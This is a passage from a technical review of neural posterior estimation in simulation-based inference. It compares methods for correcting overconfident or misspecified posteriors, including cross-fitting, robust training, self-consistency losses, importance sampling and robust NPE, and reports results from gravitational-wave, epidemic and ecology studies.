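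Falkiewicz and colleagues penalise poor coverage directly. If $\mathrm{EC}(1-\alpha)$ is the expected coverage of regions with stated level $1-\alpha$, a penalty against overconfidence can take a form such as

$$\lambda \int_0^1 \max\big\{0,\; (1-\alpha) - \mathrm{EC}(1-\alpha)\big\}^2\,d\alpha.$$

Another version also penalizes posteriors that are too wide. Counting how many parameters fall inside their credible regions gives no useful gradient, because small changes in the network's weights usually leave the count unchanged. Training therefore needs a smooth approximation to the count. It also has to estimate coverage for every batch of simulations, so this penalty takes more computation than balancing.

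### Cross-fitting

Regier traces much of the overconfidence to fitting the center and the width on the same simulations. As training continues, the network partly memorises the training parameters. Its errors on the training set become smaller than its errors on new data, and it learns a width that matches the smaller errors. Let $c_i$ be the estimated posterior mean for training pair $i$, and let $\theta_i'$ be a fresh draw from the exact posterior for the same data. For a single parameter, with the training data sets held fixed,

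$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta_i' - c_i)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\theta_i - c_i)^2\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_i, c_i).$$

The covariance is positive if the estimate follows the particular parameter value in the training set. Cross-fitting removes it in four steps:

1. Split the simulations into groups, usually ten.
2. For each group, train a network on the other groups to predict the posterior mean.
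3. Compute each network's errors on the group it did not train on.
4. Train a density estimator on these errors. Its output, shifted by the predicted mean, is the posterior.

The errors in step 3 include the true posterior spread and the mean network's mistakes. An inaccurate mean network therefore leads to a wider posterior, at least on simulated data.

Regier measures calibration by dividing the squared error of the mean by the reported variance and averaging the result. A score of 1 is ideal, and a higher score means overconfidence. On three synthetic problems with 20 or 200 parameters and 10,000 simulations each, ordinary NPE scored as high as 1.51. Cross-fitting stayed within a few percent of 1, except on one problem with spline flows, where it reached 1.15.

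Regier also applied the method to gravitational lensing. The task was to reconstruct a background galaxy as a grid of 256 pixels from a distorted image, again with 10,000 training simulations.

| Method | Median held-out log density (nats) | Calibration score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NPE | 2.59 | 1.20 | 7 minutes |
| Mixture of 50 NPE networks | 29.83 | 0.81 | 5.8 hours |
| Cross-fitting | 60.05 | 1.03 | 1 hour |
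| Cross-fitting with extra averaging | 88.08 | 1.00 | 3.6 hours |

Cross-fitting gave a better posterior than the large mixture in less time. Its advantage was negligible on problems with only two parameters. Regier also expects little benefit when simulations run fast enough to use new ones at every training step, because the network then has no fixed set of simulations to memorise.

### Training for the worst nearby distribution

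Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, treat the training set as an imperfect sample and prepare for distributions close to it. They start from the objective

$$\min_\phi \; \max_{\tilde{P}:\, W_2(\tilde{P}, P_n) \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{P}}\big[-\log q_\phi(\theta \mid x)\big],$$

where $P_n$ is the set of $n$ training pairs. The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Training thus minimises the worst loss over all distributions within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the simulations.

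Finding the worst distribution exactly is expensive, but there is a simple approximation for small $\varepsilon$. Suppose training pair $i$ moves by a small vector $v_i$. Its loss then changes by about $v_i \cdot g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to both the data and the parameters. The squared lengths of the moves can average at most $\varepsilon^2$, so the largest possible increase in the average loss gives the objective

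$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) + \varepsilon \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|g_i\|^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

A narrow posterior has steep gradients, so the extra term favors wider ones. With high probability, the worst-case loss for a large enough $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the average loss over all possible simulations. The values of $\varepsilon$ that Laplante and colleagues can compute for this guarantee are far too large to be useful, so they choose $\varepsilon$ with held-out simulations.

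They compared their robust training method with ordinary NPE, balanced NPE and the coverage penalty on four benchmark problems. The robust posteriors were conservative on one problem and had nearly perfect coverage on two. On a predator-prey model, they were still slightly overconfident with 1,024 simulations. Balanced NPE was overconfident on two problems when there were few simulations. The coverage penalty usually produced conservative posteriors, but some training runs failed numerically. Robust training also gave the highest held-out log density overall.

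The differences were clearer on a cosmology problem with only 900 training simulations. Ordinary NPE was severely overconfident. Balancing left much of that overconfidence, the coverage penalty left less, and robust training came closest to the stated coverage. Robust training took about 1.25 times as long as ordinary NPE on a graphics processor, but tuning $\varepsilon$ added much more time. In one example, a single training run took 93 seconds and the full procedure took 1,521 seconds.

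### Why good coverage is a weak target

A network that always returns the prior has perfect expected coverage because its credible region $R$ is the same for every data set:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta, x)}\big[\mathbb{1}\{\theta \in R\}\big] = \int_R p(\theta)\,d\theta = 1-\alpha.$$

A coverage test can't detect that a network has discarded half the data, because the exact posterior given only the first half of a time series has perfect coverage. Errors can also cancel across data sets. If a network's 95% regions contain the truth 100% of the time on half the data sets and 90% of the time on the other half, its average coverage is exactly 95%.

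A useless posterior could therefore satisfy a penalty on coverage alone, so the usual NPE loss is needed to keep the posterior informative. Laplante and colleagues found a related problem when tuning $\varepsilon$. The coverage error of the 95% regions fell almost steadily as $\varepsilon$ grew, so choosing $\varepsilon$ by this error made the posteriors wider than necessary. They instead used a measure based on KL divergence, which penalises errors in both directions and is not generally zero for the prior.

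Coverage can depend on the scale used for the parameter. For a standard Gaussian $\theta$, the 95% highest-density region runs from about −1.95 to 1.95. The corresponding region for $e^\theta$ runs from 0.03 to 5.23, or from about −3.5 to 1.65 when converted back to $\theta$. An approximate posterior can therefore be conservative on one scale and overconfident on another. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* recommends choosing a scale on which experts would consider a flat distribution uncertain. According to the thesis, many applied papers now report expected coverage.

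### Calibrating the regions after training

Conformal prediction adjusts the credible regions of a trained network. In a version by Patel and colleagues, the user simulates $N_c$ new pairs $(\theta, x)$ and gives each one the score $1/q_\phi(\theta \mid x)$, which is high when the network assigns low density to the true parameter. The threshold is the $\lceil (N_c+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score. For a new observation, the region contains every parameter value whose score is at most the threshold.

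The guarantee requires the new pair of true parameter and observation to be exchangeable with the calibration pairs, meaning that the order of the pairs carries no information. Apart from ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the $N_c + 1$ scores, so it stays within the threshold with probability at least $1-\alpha$, however bad the network is. This probability is again an average over data sets. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* cites a proof that, for rich data such as real numbers, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual data set without further assumptions.

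An observation affected by a simulation gap is not exchangeable with simulated ones. The Gaussian toy problem shows that conformal calibration may then help very little. At the unfamiliar value $s = 2.24$, the 95% interval from the constructed head with a log-width slope of −1 contains only about 3% of the exact posterior's mass. Conformal calibration on simulated data sets a density threshold of about 0.58, which lengthens the interval there from 1.96 to about 2.5 reported widths on each side. Because the center is off by 8.5 reported widths, the new interval still contains only about 4% of the exact posterior's mass.

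### What could help outside the simulations

The same objection applies to the training methods, because they learn how much width to add from the simulator's own data and nothing ensures that they add more for data unlike it. Even the shuffled pairs used in balancing contain only simulated data sets, and cross-fitting tests each network on simulations from the same source. Regier excluded one run of a synthetic problem from the comparison for every method because a single test parameter far beyond the training range dominated the calibration score.

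A similar limit appeared in real gamma-ray observations, where cross-fitting was used to calibrate a learned simulator instead of the posterior network. In *Learning the cosmic-ray background of Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes with normalizing flows*, Eckner, Calore and colleagues (2026) trained a model of background events on 55 observing runs. Cross-fitting showed that the background rate varied by about 15% between runs in ways the model could not predict. For the source MSH 15-52, one of two targets near the edge of the training conditions, the predicted rate was off by 10% over 20 runs. If the errors were independent between runs, as the uncertainty model assumes, their average should have been only about $15\%/\sqrt{20} \approx 3.4\%$. Eckner and colleagues had to infer the background rate together with the properties of the source.

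Ensembles could plausibly help because networks that give similar results on familiar data may extrapolate differently. Suppose five networks each give a width of 0.029 in the toy problem, but their centers scatter with a standard deviation of 0.25. The ensemble's width is then about 0.25. But if all five centers are off by the same amount in the same direction, the ensemble is as overconfident as its members. Ensembles have more direct evidence on distorted data than the other methods in this section, but the results are mixed. They helped in most of Cannon and colleagues' tests but barely helped against Gloeckler and colleagues' attacks.

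The Bayesian network with the special prior could in theory do better on unfamiliar data. In its Gaussian process, the outputs for two data sets are strongly correlated only if the data sets are similar. Training on simulations would therefore leave the outputs for a very different data set almost unchanged, and their average would still be the simulator's prior. But the network only approximates the process, and de la Brassinne Bonardeaux matched the two on data drawn from within the estimated range of each simulated variable. This might help with unusual combinations of ordinary values, but it doesn't ensure that the network behaves like the process at $s = 2.24$ in the toy problem, which is far outside the simulated range. The reported experiments tested the network only on simulated data.

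Robust training covers some changes in the data by design, provided that the changed distribution stays inside the Wasserstein ball. If a fraction $f$ of the data sets moves by a distance $D$, the new distribution is inside the ball as long as

$$f D^2 \le \varepsilon^2.$$

In one experiment by Laplante and colleagues, $\varepsilon = 0.14$ gave the lowest test loss. With standardised summaries, a ball of that size allows every data set to shift by 0.14 standard deviations, or only about one in 15,000 to shift by 17 standard deviations, as in the toy problem, whereas a faulty instrument would shift all of them. The ball also tends to shrink as the training set grows, because it is meant to cover sampling error, but the simulation gap stays the same size.

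Laplante and colleagues leave tests on out-of-simulation data to future work, but some indirect evidence suggests their penalty might help there. For an accurate network, the part of the penalty that involves the data is close to the average trace of the Fisher information matrix. Gloeckler and colleagues penalised the same trace, which made their networks more cautious under small adversarial attacks.

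## Recovering the exact posterior of the assumed model

Some researchers want the network to return the exact posterior that Bayes' rule gives under the assumed model, even for data the simulator would never produce. A wider posterior may be safer than a narrow one in the wrong place, but it is still not the exact one. These researchers treat the network's error on unfamiliar data as a numerical error, like the error from stopping a sampler too early, and try to correct it. Kühmichel and colleagues warn that if the output no longer follows from Bayes' rule under the assumed model, it is unclear what its error bars mean. Once the posterior is correct, scientists can attribute a poor fit to the simulator or the prior rather than the network, and criticise the model in the usual way. Whether the exact posterior is worth having when the model is wrong is a separate dispute.

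The correction requires information that the training simulations lack, and the likelihood can supply it. A user who can evaluate $p(x \mid \theta)$ can check the network's posterior on any data set, simulated or real.

### Self-consistency training

Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\theta \mid x)}.$$

The left side does not contain $\theta$, so the ratio on the right is the same for every parameter value. If an inaccurate neural posterior replaces the exact one, the ratio varies with $\theta$. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, penalise this variation on $M$ real data sets $x^*_m$ whose true parameters are unknown:

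$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SC}}(\phi) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{Var}_{\theta \sim q_t(\theta \mid x^*_m)}\big[\log p(x^*_m \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta) - \log q_\phi(\theta \mid x^*_m)\big].$$

The parameter values come from $q_t$, the network's posterior at the current training step. The full objective is the usual NPE loss on simulations plus $\lambda$ times this self-consistency loss.

If the ratio equals a constant $A$ everywhere, then $q_\phi(\theta \mid x) = p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)/A$. A density integrates to one, so $A$ must be $p(x)$, and $q_\phi$ is the exact posterior. This holds only if the draws cover every region where the exact posterior has mass.

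The NPE loss has the same minimum as the self-consistency loss, so in principle $\lambda$ does not trade accuracy for robustness. Its main role is to keep training stable. Early in training, the estimated posterior can be so inaccurate that the self-consistency loss takes extreme values. On harder problems, Mishra and colleagues therefore start with $\lambda = 0$ and raise it gradually to 1.

### How the loss corrects a wrong width

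Suppose the exact posterior is $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$ and the network returns $\mathcal{N}(m, w^2)$. Let $r = w/\sigma$ be the relative width and $d = (m - \mu)/\sigma$ the error of the center. For draws from the network's posterior, the variance in the loss is

$$r^2 d^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - r^2)^2,$$

which is zero only if $r = 1$ and $d = 0$. If the center is right but the width is too small, the network's density falls faster than the likelihood times the prior, so the ratio rises on both sides of the center. Widening the posterior flattens it. With the draws held fixed, a gradient step widens a posterior that is too narrow, narrows one that is too wide, and moves the center towards $\mu$.

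This also works for data outside the simulations. In the Gaussian toy problem, an observed standard deviation of 2.24 contributes a tiny factor to the likelihood, but that factor is the same for every $\theta$, so it adds a constant to the logarithm and doesn't affect the variance. At this observation, the constructed head with a log-width slope of −1 has $r = 0.29$ and $d = 2.5$, which gives a loss of about 0.94. Its average loss on simulated data is about 0.03, so the real observation provides a much stronger training signal.

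However, the size of the loss is a poor measure of the error. A spike of almost zero width has a loss of about 0.5 almost wherever it lies, because the draws all fall inside the spike and the loss checks the ratio only there. The head with a slope of +1, whose posterior is too wide but covers the right values, has a loss of about 131. Holding the draws fixed during training also matters. If training could lower the loss by moving them, a posterior centered more than one exact width from $\mu$ could lower its loss by shrinking.

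### Results on shifted and real data

Mishra and colleagues first inferred the ten means of a Gaussian, each with a standard normal prior. They trained on 1,024 simulations and 32 unlabelled data sets centered at 3 in every coordinate, then tested observations centered at values from 0 to 11. Ordinary NPE's posterior collapsed to almost zero width for observations centered at 2 or above. With the self-consistency loss, the posterior stayed close to the exact one up to 11, which is nearly 8 standard deviations from the center of the simulated data in every coordinate. Four unlabelled data sets were enough for a clear improvement, but they had to differ at least slightly from the simulations.

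This problem makes extrapolation relatively easy. The exact posterior's mean is half the observation and its width is constant, so the network only has to extend a straight line and a constant. The test data also lie in the same direction from the origin as the unlabelled data.

A test on real data gave more modest results for data sets left out of training. The model predicts yearly changes in air passenger numbers from 15 European countries to the United States. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from reference posteriors computed with Stan, a widely used MCMC program. Each average covers all 15 countries, of which 0, 4, 8 or 15 contributed to the self-consistency loss.

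| Parameter | None (ordinary NPE) | 4 countries | 8 countries | 15 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.086 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| Effect of the previous change | 0.161 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| Effect of household debt | 0.154 | 0.112 | 0.068 | 0.014 |
| Effect of GDP per person | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.064 | 0.013 |
| Log of the noise level | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.170 | 0.011 |

The errors almost vanished when the self-consistency loss included all 15 countries, but the error in the noise level hardly changed when it included only four. Even with 40,960 simulations, ordinary NPE had an error of 0.227 in the noise level, compared with 0.016 when the loss used all 15 countries. In a related experiment on the same data, *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy improved mainly for the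 countries included in the loss.

The method also helped with a seven-parameter model of a neuron's voltage, which produces series of 200 points. The unlabelled series came from a wider range of parameters than the training simulations. On 1,000 test series from outside the training distribution, the self-consistency loss reduced the bias of the posterior's predictions in almost every case.

### When the likelihood is learned too

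Many simulators have no likelihood that a user can evaluate. NLE can supply a learned one, but minimizing the self-consistency loss then no longer guarantees the exact posterior, because any posterior and likelihood networks that are consistent with each other minimize it. For example, the loss is zero if the posterior network always returns the prior and the likelihood network gives the same value for every $\theta$. The ordinary training losses prevent this on simulated data, but not necessarily on other data.

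A learned likelihood can also be badly wrong on unfamiliar data, as the earlier toy-problem calculation showed. Self-consistency training would teach the posterior network to reproduce that error.

The experiments are consistent with this explanation. Kucharský and colleagues modelled how quickly and accurately 17 people told words from non-words, and used the networks to estimate $p(x)$, which is needed to compare models. The estimates were almost perfect when the loss used the true likelihood and included all 17 people, but the loss did not improve them when the likelihood was learned. On Gaussian problems, the loss's benefit with a learned likelihood was inconsistent.

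They conclude that the likelihood network has to be accurate near the exact posterior, whose location is unknown. Training it on a wider range of parameters sometimes helped. They also suggest retraining it repeatedly on simulations from the current posterior. Both remedies can work if an unusual parameter value explains the observation, but neither provides simulations close to an observation that no parameter value can reproduce.

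Even with a true likelihood, adapting a network to new data can make it perform worse. In *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026) applied the self-consistency loss to one group of data sets after another. In a regression problem with nine public data sets and one simulated one, the final network did worse than one trained only on simulations, because each update overwrote what the network had learned from earlier data. Keeping a few earlier data sets in the loss largely prevented this.

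### Reweighting the draws

Importance sampling leaves the network unchanged and corrects its output for one observation at a time. The user draws $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ from the neural posterior and gives each draw the weight

$$\omega_i = \frac{p(x \mid \theta_i)\,p(\theta_i)}{q_\phi(\theta_i \mid x)}.$$

Self-consistency training pushes this ratio toward a constant. Draws from regions where the network assigns too little probability get large weights, and the weighted draws represent the exact posterior. The average weight estimates $p(x)$.

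Unequal weights reduce the amount of information in the sample. The effective sample size and the sample efficiency measure this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \omega_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \omega_i^2}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}.$$

A perfect neural posterior has an efficiency of 1. If one draw has nearly all the weight, the effective sample size is close to 1, however many draws there are.

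Li and colleagues use Pareto-smoothed importance sampling, which fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights and uses the fit to smooth them. The fitted shape parameter $\hat{k}$ measures how heavy the tail of the weights is. With more than 2,000 draws, Li and colleagues accept the result if $\hat{k}$ is at most 0.7. As $\hat{k}$ rises above 0.7, the number of draws needed soon becomes impractical.

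For the Gaussian example, when the neural posterior is too narrow, the theoretical shape parameter is $1 - r^2$, where $r$ is the neural posterior's width divided by the exact posterior's width. This reaches 0.7 at $r = 0.55$, so reweighting can't reliably repair a posterior about half as wide as it should be. A posterior that is too wide is much easier to correct because its weights are bounded.

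### Gravitational waves

Gravitational-wave astronomy suits this method because researchers can evaluate the likelihood but standard samplers are slow. In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) analysed 42 black hole mergers with two signal models, and the median efficiencies were 10.9% and 4.4%. With the slower model, an event took about 10 hours on 64 processor cores. They estimate that standard samplers would need several months.

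Reweighting also corrected visible errors. For the event GW151012, the largest divergence between any single parameter's posterior and its MCMC counterpart fell from 0.053 to 0.002 nats, about the level at which researchers in the field treat two results as indistinguishable.

Low efficiency can reveal corrupted or deceptive data. A recording with a noise burst but no signal had an efficiency of about 0.001%. Dax and colleagues also altered random noise until the network returned almost the same posterior as for GW150914. The efficiency was 0.006% for the altered noise, compared with 1.48% for the real event with the same network. But low efficiency does not always mean that the reported parameters are badly wrong, because errors in the full 15-dimensional posterior can lower it even when the distributions of individual parameters are accurate.

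*BilbyFlow* (Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues, 2026) adds NPE with importance sampling to Bilby, a software package many gravitational-wave researchers use. Of 38 high-mass events, 29 had an efficiency above 1%, and those took between 3 minutes and 1.5 hours to analyze. Some of the others took up to 35 hours, so the correction can use up much of the time the network saves.

### When the draws miss the region that matters

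Reweighting can't create draws in places the network never samples. Of the two heads constructed for the toy problem, the one that is too wide has a standard deviation of 2.24 and an efficiency of about 31%, so a few thousand draws are plenty.

The narrow head's center is 8.5 of its own widths from the exact posterior's center. Ten thousand draws typically reach less than 4 widths in that direction and cover only about 8% of the exact posterior's mass. Reweighting moves the result towards the edge of the sampled region, and the estimate of $p(x)$ is typically less than a tenth of the true value. Adding draws helps very little. The theoretical shape parameter is 0.92, so the Pareto diagnostic should usually give a warning.

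The diagnostics do not detect a separate peak that the draws miss completely. Suppose that in the ball-throw example the low angle and the high one each have half the exact posterior probability, but the network returns only the low angle, with the right shape around it. Every draw then has the same weight, $p(x)/2$. The efficiency is 100%, the Pareto diagnostic shows no heavy tail, and the self-consistency loss is zero. The only error in the weights is that they average $p(x)/2$ instead of $p(x)$, and the user has no independent value of $p(x)$ to compare with that average.

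Dax and colleagues expect the NPE training loss to make the neural posterior cover the exact one, but it does so only for simulated data. Their importance-sampling efficiency fell towards zero as they added draws for GW200129, a gravitational-wave event that both signal models may describe poorly. This suggests that the neural posterior did not cover the exact one.

They recommend checking whether the estimate of $p(x)$ stabilizes as the number of draws grows. Sudden jumps show that rare draws with huge weights are still appearing. For GW151012, they repeated the importance sampling with draws based on a standard sampler instead of the network, and the two estimates of $\log p(x)$ differed by only 0.01. This comparison could reveal a peak that the network missed, but it requires the slow computation that the network was meant to avoid.

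### MCMC as the fallback

If reweighting fails, the user can run MCMC on the same likelihood. Li and colleagues did this in the last step of their workflow, starting 2,048 short chains from the network's draws and accepting the result if the chains agreed closely enough.

| Problem | Flagged data sets | Accepted after reweighting | Accepted after MCMC | Unresolved | Workflow time (minutes) | Estimated time with MCMC for all (minutes) |
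|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 477 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 15 | 85 |
| Binary outcomes | 481 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 5 | 688 |
| Perception in mice | 1,313 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 37 | 2,217 |
| Human decisions | 1,502 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 659 | 11,594 |

Reweighting was enough for most flagged data sets, though for only 55% of the flagged human-decision data sets. The unresolved cases need longer runs or a revised model. Rejected neural draws were often still useful as starting points. On the extreme-value and human-decision problems, chains started from these draws converged faster than chains started at random.

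However, if every chain starts from the neural posterior and the network has missed a distant peak, the chains may all stay near the peak it found and give similar results. Starting some chains elsewhere improves the chance of finding the missed peak.

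## Modelling the error between simulated and observed data

Reweighting and MCMC can at best return the exact posterior of the assumed model. If the simulator omits something, such as weekend delays in reporting epidemic cases, even that posterior can be narrow and wrong. Ward and colleagues argue that scientists should treat simulators as idealisations and explicitly model the difference between observed and simulated summary statistics. The aim is to make inference robust, which Kelly and colleagues take in their 2025 review to mean that a small departure from the assumed model changes the inference only slightly. They also cover robust summary statistics and robust losses as ways to achieve this.

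Using an error term also avoids extrapolation because, instead of the observation itself, the network receives corrected versions that resemble simulations.

### Correcting the observation first

Let $x$ be the summaries that the simulator would have produced and $y$ the summaries that the scientist observed. Robust NPE assumes

$$p(\theta, x, y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta),$$

where the error model $p(y \mid x)$ doesn't depend directly on the parameters. The posterior is then an average over the possible values of $x$:

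$$p(\theta \mid y) = \int p(\theta \mid x)\,p(x \mid y)\,dx.$$

The method computes this average in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary NPE network $q(\theta \mid x)$ on simulations.
2. Train a second density estimator $q(x)$ on the simulated summaries alone.
3. Use MCMC to draw corrected summaries $\tilde{x}$ with density proportional to $p(y \mid x)\,q(x)$.
4. For each $\tilde{x}$, draw a parameter value from $q(\theta \mid \tilde{x})$.

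If the error model allows no error, step 3 returns the observation and the result is ordinary NPE.

Ward and colleagues use a "spike and slab" error model. After standardising the summaries, they give each one the density

$$p(y_j \mid x_j) = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{N}(y_j;\, x_j, \sigma^2) + \rho\,\mathrm{Cauchy}(y_j;\, x_j, \tau),$$

with $\rho = 0.5$, $\sigma = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.25$. The spike is the narrow Gaussian, which forces the corrected summary to match the observed one almost exactly. The slab is a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails allow very large errors.

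For each draw, the sampler also records whether a summary's error came from the spike or the slab. The share of draws in which it came from the slab estimates the probability that the simulator can't reproduce that summary. A share above the prior value of 0.5 is evidence of a misfit.

A simpler approach is to add the error to the training simulations and run ordinary NPE. But the user then has to retrain the network for every new error model, and the output doesn't show which summary statistic causes the mismatch.

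### Two summaries that disagree

An example shows how the error model determines which conflicting summaries the inference relies on. Suppose $\theta$ has a standard normal prior, and the simulator returns two measurements of it, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The observed values are 0.5 and 3.0, and the gap between them is almost 18 times the standard deviation of the difference in simulations.

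The exact posterior compromises. Its mean is 1.74 and its standard deviation is 0.07, so it rules out both measurements.

With the settings above, the error model includes four explanations. Each has a prior probability of 1/4, which Bayes' rule updates according to how well the explanation predicts the data.

| Summaries with a large error | Density of the data | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
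| Neither | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Second only | 0.0045 | 0.53 |
| First only | 0.00006 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.0039 | 0.46 |

The slab probability of the second summary is therefore 0.99. True values near 0.5 and near 3 would otherwise be equally plausible, but the prior favours 0.5 because 3 is three prior standard deviations from the prior mean. About nine tenths of the posterior lies between 0 and 1.

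The first summary has a slab probability of 0.47, only slightly below its prior value, because nothing else confirms it. If a third measurement of the same kind were also 0.5, that probability would fall to about 0.3.

The tie can also remain. If the two measurements are −1.25 and 1.25, each has a slab probability of about 0.76, and the posterior has a peak near each value. Ward and colleagues describe the same pattern in one of their examples. Something is clearly wrong, but the data can't show which summary is at fault.

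### Results on four simulators

Ward and colleagues tested robust NPE with 50,000 simulations and 1,000 distorted observations per problem. The table gives the mean squared error of the posterior mean. They standardised the parameters using their prior mean and variance, so always guessing the prior mean would give an error of about 1.

| Problem | Parameter | NPE | NPE trained on noisy simulations | Robust NPE |
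|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, wrong variance | Mean | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Gaussian, extra noise | Ten means (average) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Tumor cells | Cell rate | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Tumor cells | Parent rate | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Tumor cells | Daughter rate | 1.92 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Epidemic | Infection rate | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Epidemic | Recovery rate | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

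The largest gain was on the epidemic problem, where ordinary NPE estimated the infection rate worse than guessing the prior mean would. Robust NPE also had more conservative coverage. On the tumor problem, robust NPE still did worse than guessing the prior mean for the daughter rate, which sets how many cells around each tumor center become cancerous.

The slab probabilities identified the fault in three of the problems: the variance in the first Gaussian problem, which is similar to the toy problem, the number of cancer cells in the tumor data, and the correlation between one day's count and the next in the epidemic. The discrepancy in that correlation can look small. *Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood for Simulation-based Inference* uses a version of the epidemic in which the observed correlation was 0.9957, while the simulated ones clustered tightly around 0.9997.

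In the epidemic example, the robust posterior was much narrower than the ordinary one, so the method doesn't simply widen the posterior. It gave little indication of error in the Gaussian problem with extra noise, because moderate errors in all ten summaries look much like ordinary variation.

### Adjustment parameters for neural likelihoods

*Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood* applies the idea to NLE. It subtracts an unknown adjustment $\Gamma$ from the observed summaries and infers it together with the parameters:

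$$p(\theta, \Gamma \mid y) \propto q(y - \Gamma \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,p(\Gamma).$$

Each component of $\Gamma$ has a Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero and so favors small adjustments. Its scale is 0.3 times the absolute value of the standardised observed summary. Moving a summary to the simulated average therefore lowers the log prior density by $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$ nats compared with leaving it alone, however far away it started. A fixed scale of 1 worked for mild faults but failed to detect severe ones. The user finds the summaries that don't fit by looking for adjustments whose posterior has moved away from the prior.

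In one problem, the data were five points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, with the fifth corrupted to (23.41, −178.90). The method's adjusted likelihood recovered the separate peaks of the posterior based on the four good points. Robust NPE failed because it could not correct such an extreme point.

A test on real data used the movements of 66 Fowler's toads, reduced to 48 summary statistics. One parameter controls how often toads make very long moves, and lower values make such moves more frequent.

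| Method | Simulations | 95% interval for this parameter | MMD between predicted and observed summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential NLE | 10,000 | 1.63 to 1.95 | 0.015 |
| Sequential NLE with adjustments | 10,000 | 1.28 to 1.77 | 0.006 |
| Robust NPE | 10,000 | 1.28 to 1.84 | 0.007 |
| Robust synthetic likelihood | 25,000,000 | 1.35 to 1.80 | 0.001 |

On the real toad data, the three robust methods roughly agreed, but ordinary NLE gave different results. All four methods gave similar results on simulated toad data, so the simulator's misfit probably caused the difference. The adjustments showed that the model could not reproduce the low number of toads returning to a refuge after one day while also matching the other summaries. An ecologist can use this mismatch to improve the model.

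Coverage remained uneven, and the adjusted posteriors were still overconfident on two of the four simulated problems. On the nearly flat time series, they were much too wide, though centered on the sensible value of zero.

### Training near the observation

An error model can't help much if the networks are inaccurate even close to the data. Broad priors can cause this by producing extreme simulations. Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, mention a pulsar study whose simulated values spanned nearly 14 orders of magnitude. They give each simulation a weight $w_y(s)$ that is larger when its summaries $s$ resemble the observed ones $s_y$, and call this preconditioning. The networks then train on

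$$p_w(\theta, s) \propto w_y(s)\,p(\theta, s).$$

For any fixed $s$, the weight is the same for every $\theta$ and cancels, so $p_w(\theta \mid s) = p(\theta \mid s)$. The weights therefore leave NPE's target unchanged, but they would distort the likelihood that NLE learns.

One way to obtain the weights is to train random forests (collections of decision trees) to predict the parameters from the summaries. A simulation gets weight whenever it lands in the same branch as the observation. The alternative is a short ABC run that repeatedly discards the half of the simulations farthest from the data.

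To show what preconditioning can achieve, Kelly and colleagues define the network's excess loss at the observation as

$$\Delta(s_y) = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid s_y)}\big[-\log q_{\hat\phi}(\theta \mid s_y)\big] - \min_\phi \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid s_y)}\big[-\log q_\phi(\theta \mid s_y)\big],$$

where $\hat\phi$ are the trained weights of the network. They split it into $\Delta_{\text{est}} + \Delta_{\text{oos}}$. The estimation error $\Delta_{\text{est}}$ arises because training minimises an average over many data sets instead of the loss at this one. With $d = \|s - s_y\|$ and weights that average one, they prove under smoothness conditions that

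$$\Delta_{\text{est}} \le c_1\,\mathbb{E}[w_y d] + c_2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w_y d^2]} + c_3\,\mathbb{E}[w_y d^{\kappa}], \qquad \kappa > 1.$$

Concentrating the weights near the observation shrinks all three terms. The bound doesn't control the extrapolation error $\Delta_{\text{oos}}$, which arises when the observation lies outside what the simulator can produce, because reweighting can't add simulations there. Kelly and colleagues therefore combine preconditioning with robust NPE, which moves the observation back towards the simulated range.

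The combination changes the final posterior because the second density estimator also trains on the weighted simulations. The corrected summaries therefore have density proportional to $p(y \mid x)\,w_y(x)\,p(x)$, so the weights in effect become part of the error model and the observation counts twice. Broad weights keep this effect small, and Kelly and colleagues recommend them as the default.

The tests of the method used two simulated problems, with 20,000 simulations per data set. The first is to estimate the shape of a Weibull distribution, which produces only positive numbers, from 200 values. About 5% of the values are contaminated, and most of those are negative, so the model can't match the observed minimum. The second is to estimate seven parameters of a six-variable time series. The data contain a constant drift that the model lacks. The table gives the error and coverage for the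 Weibull shape and for the noise level of the time series.

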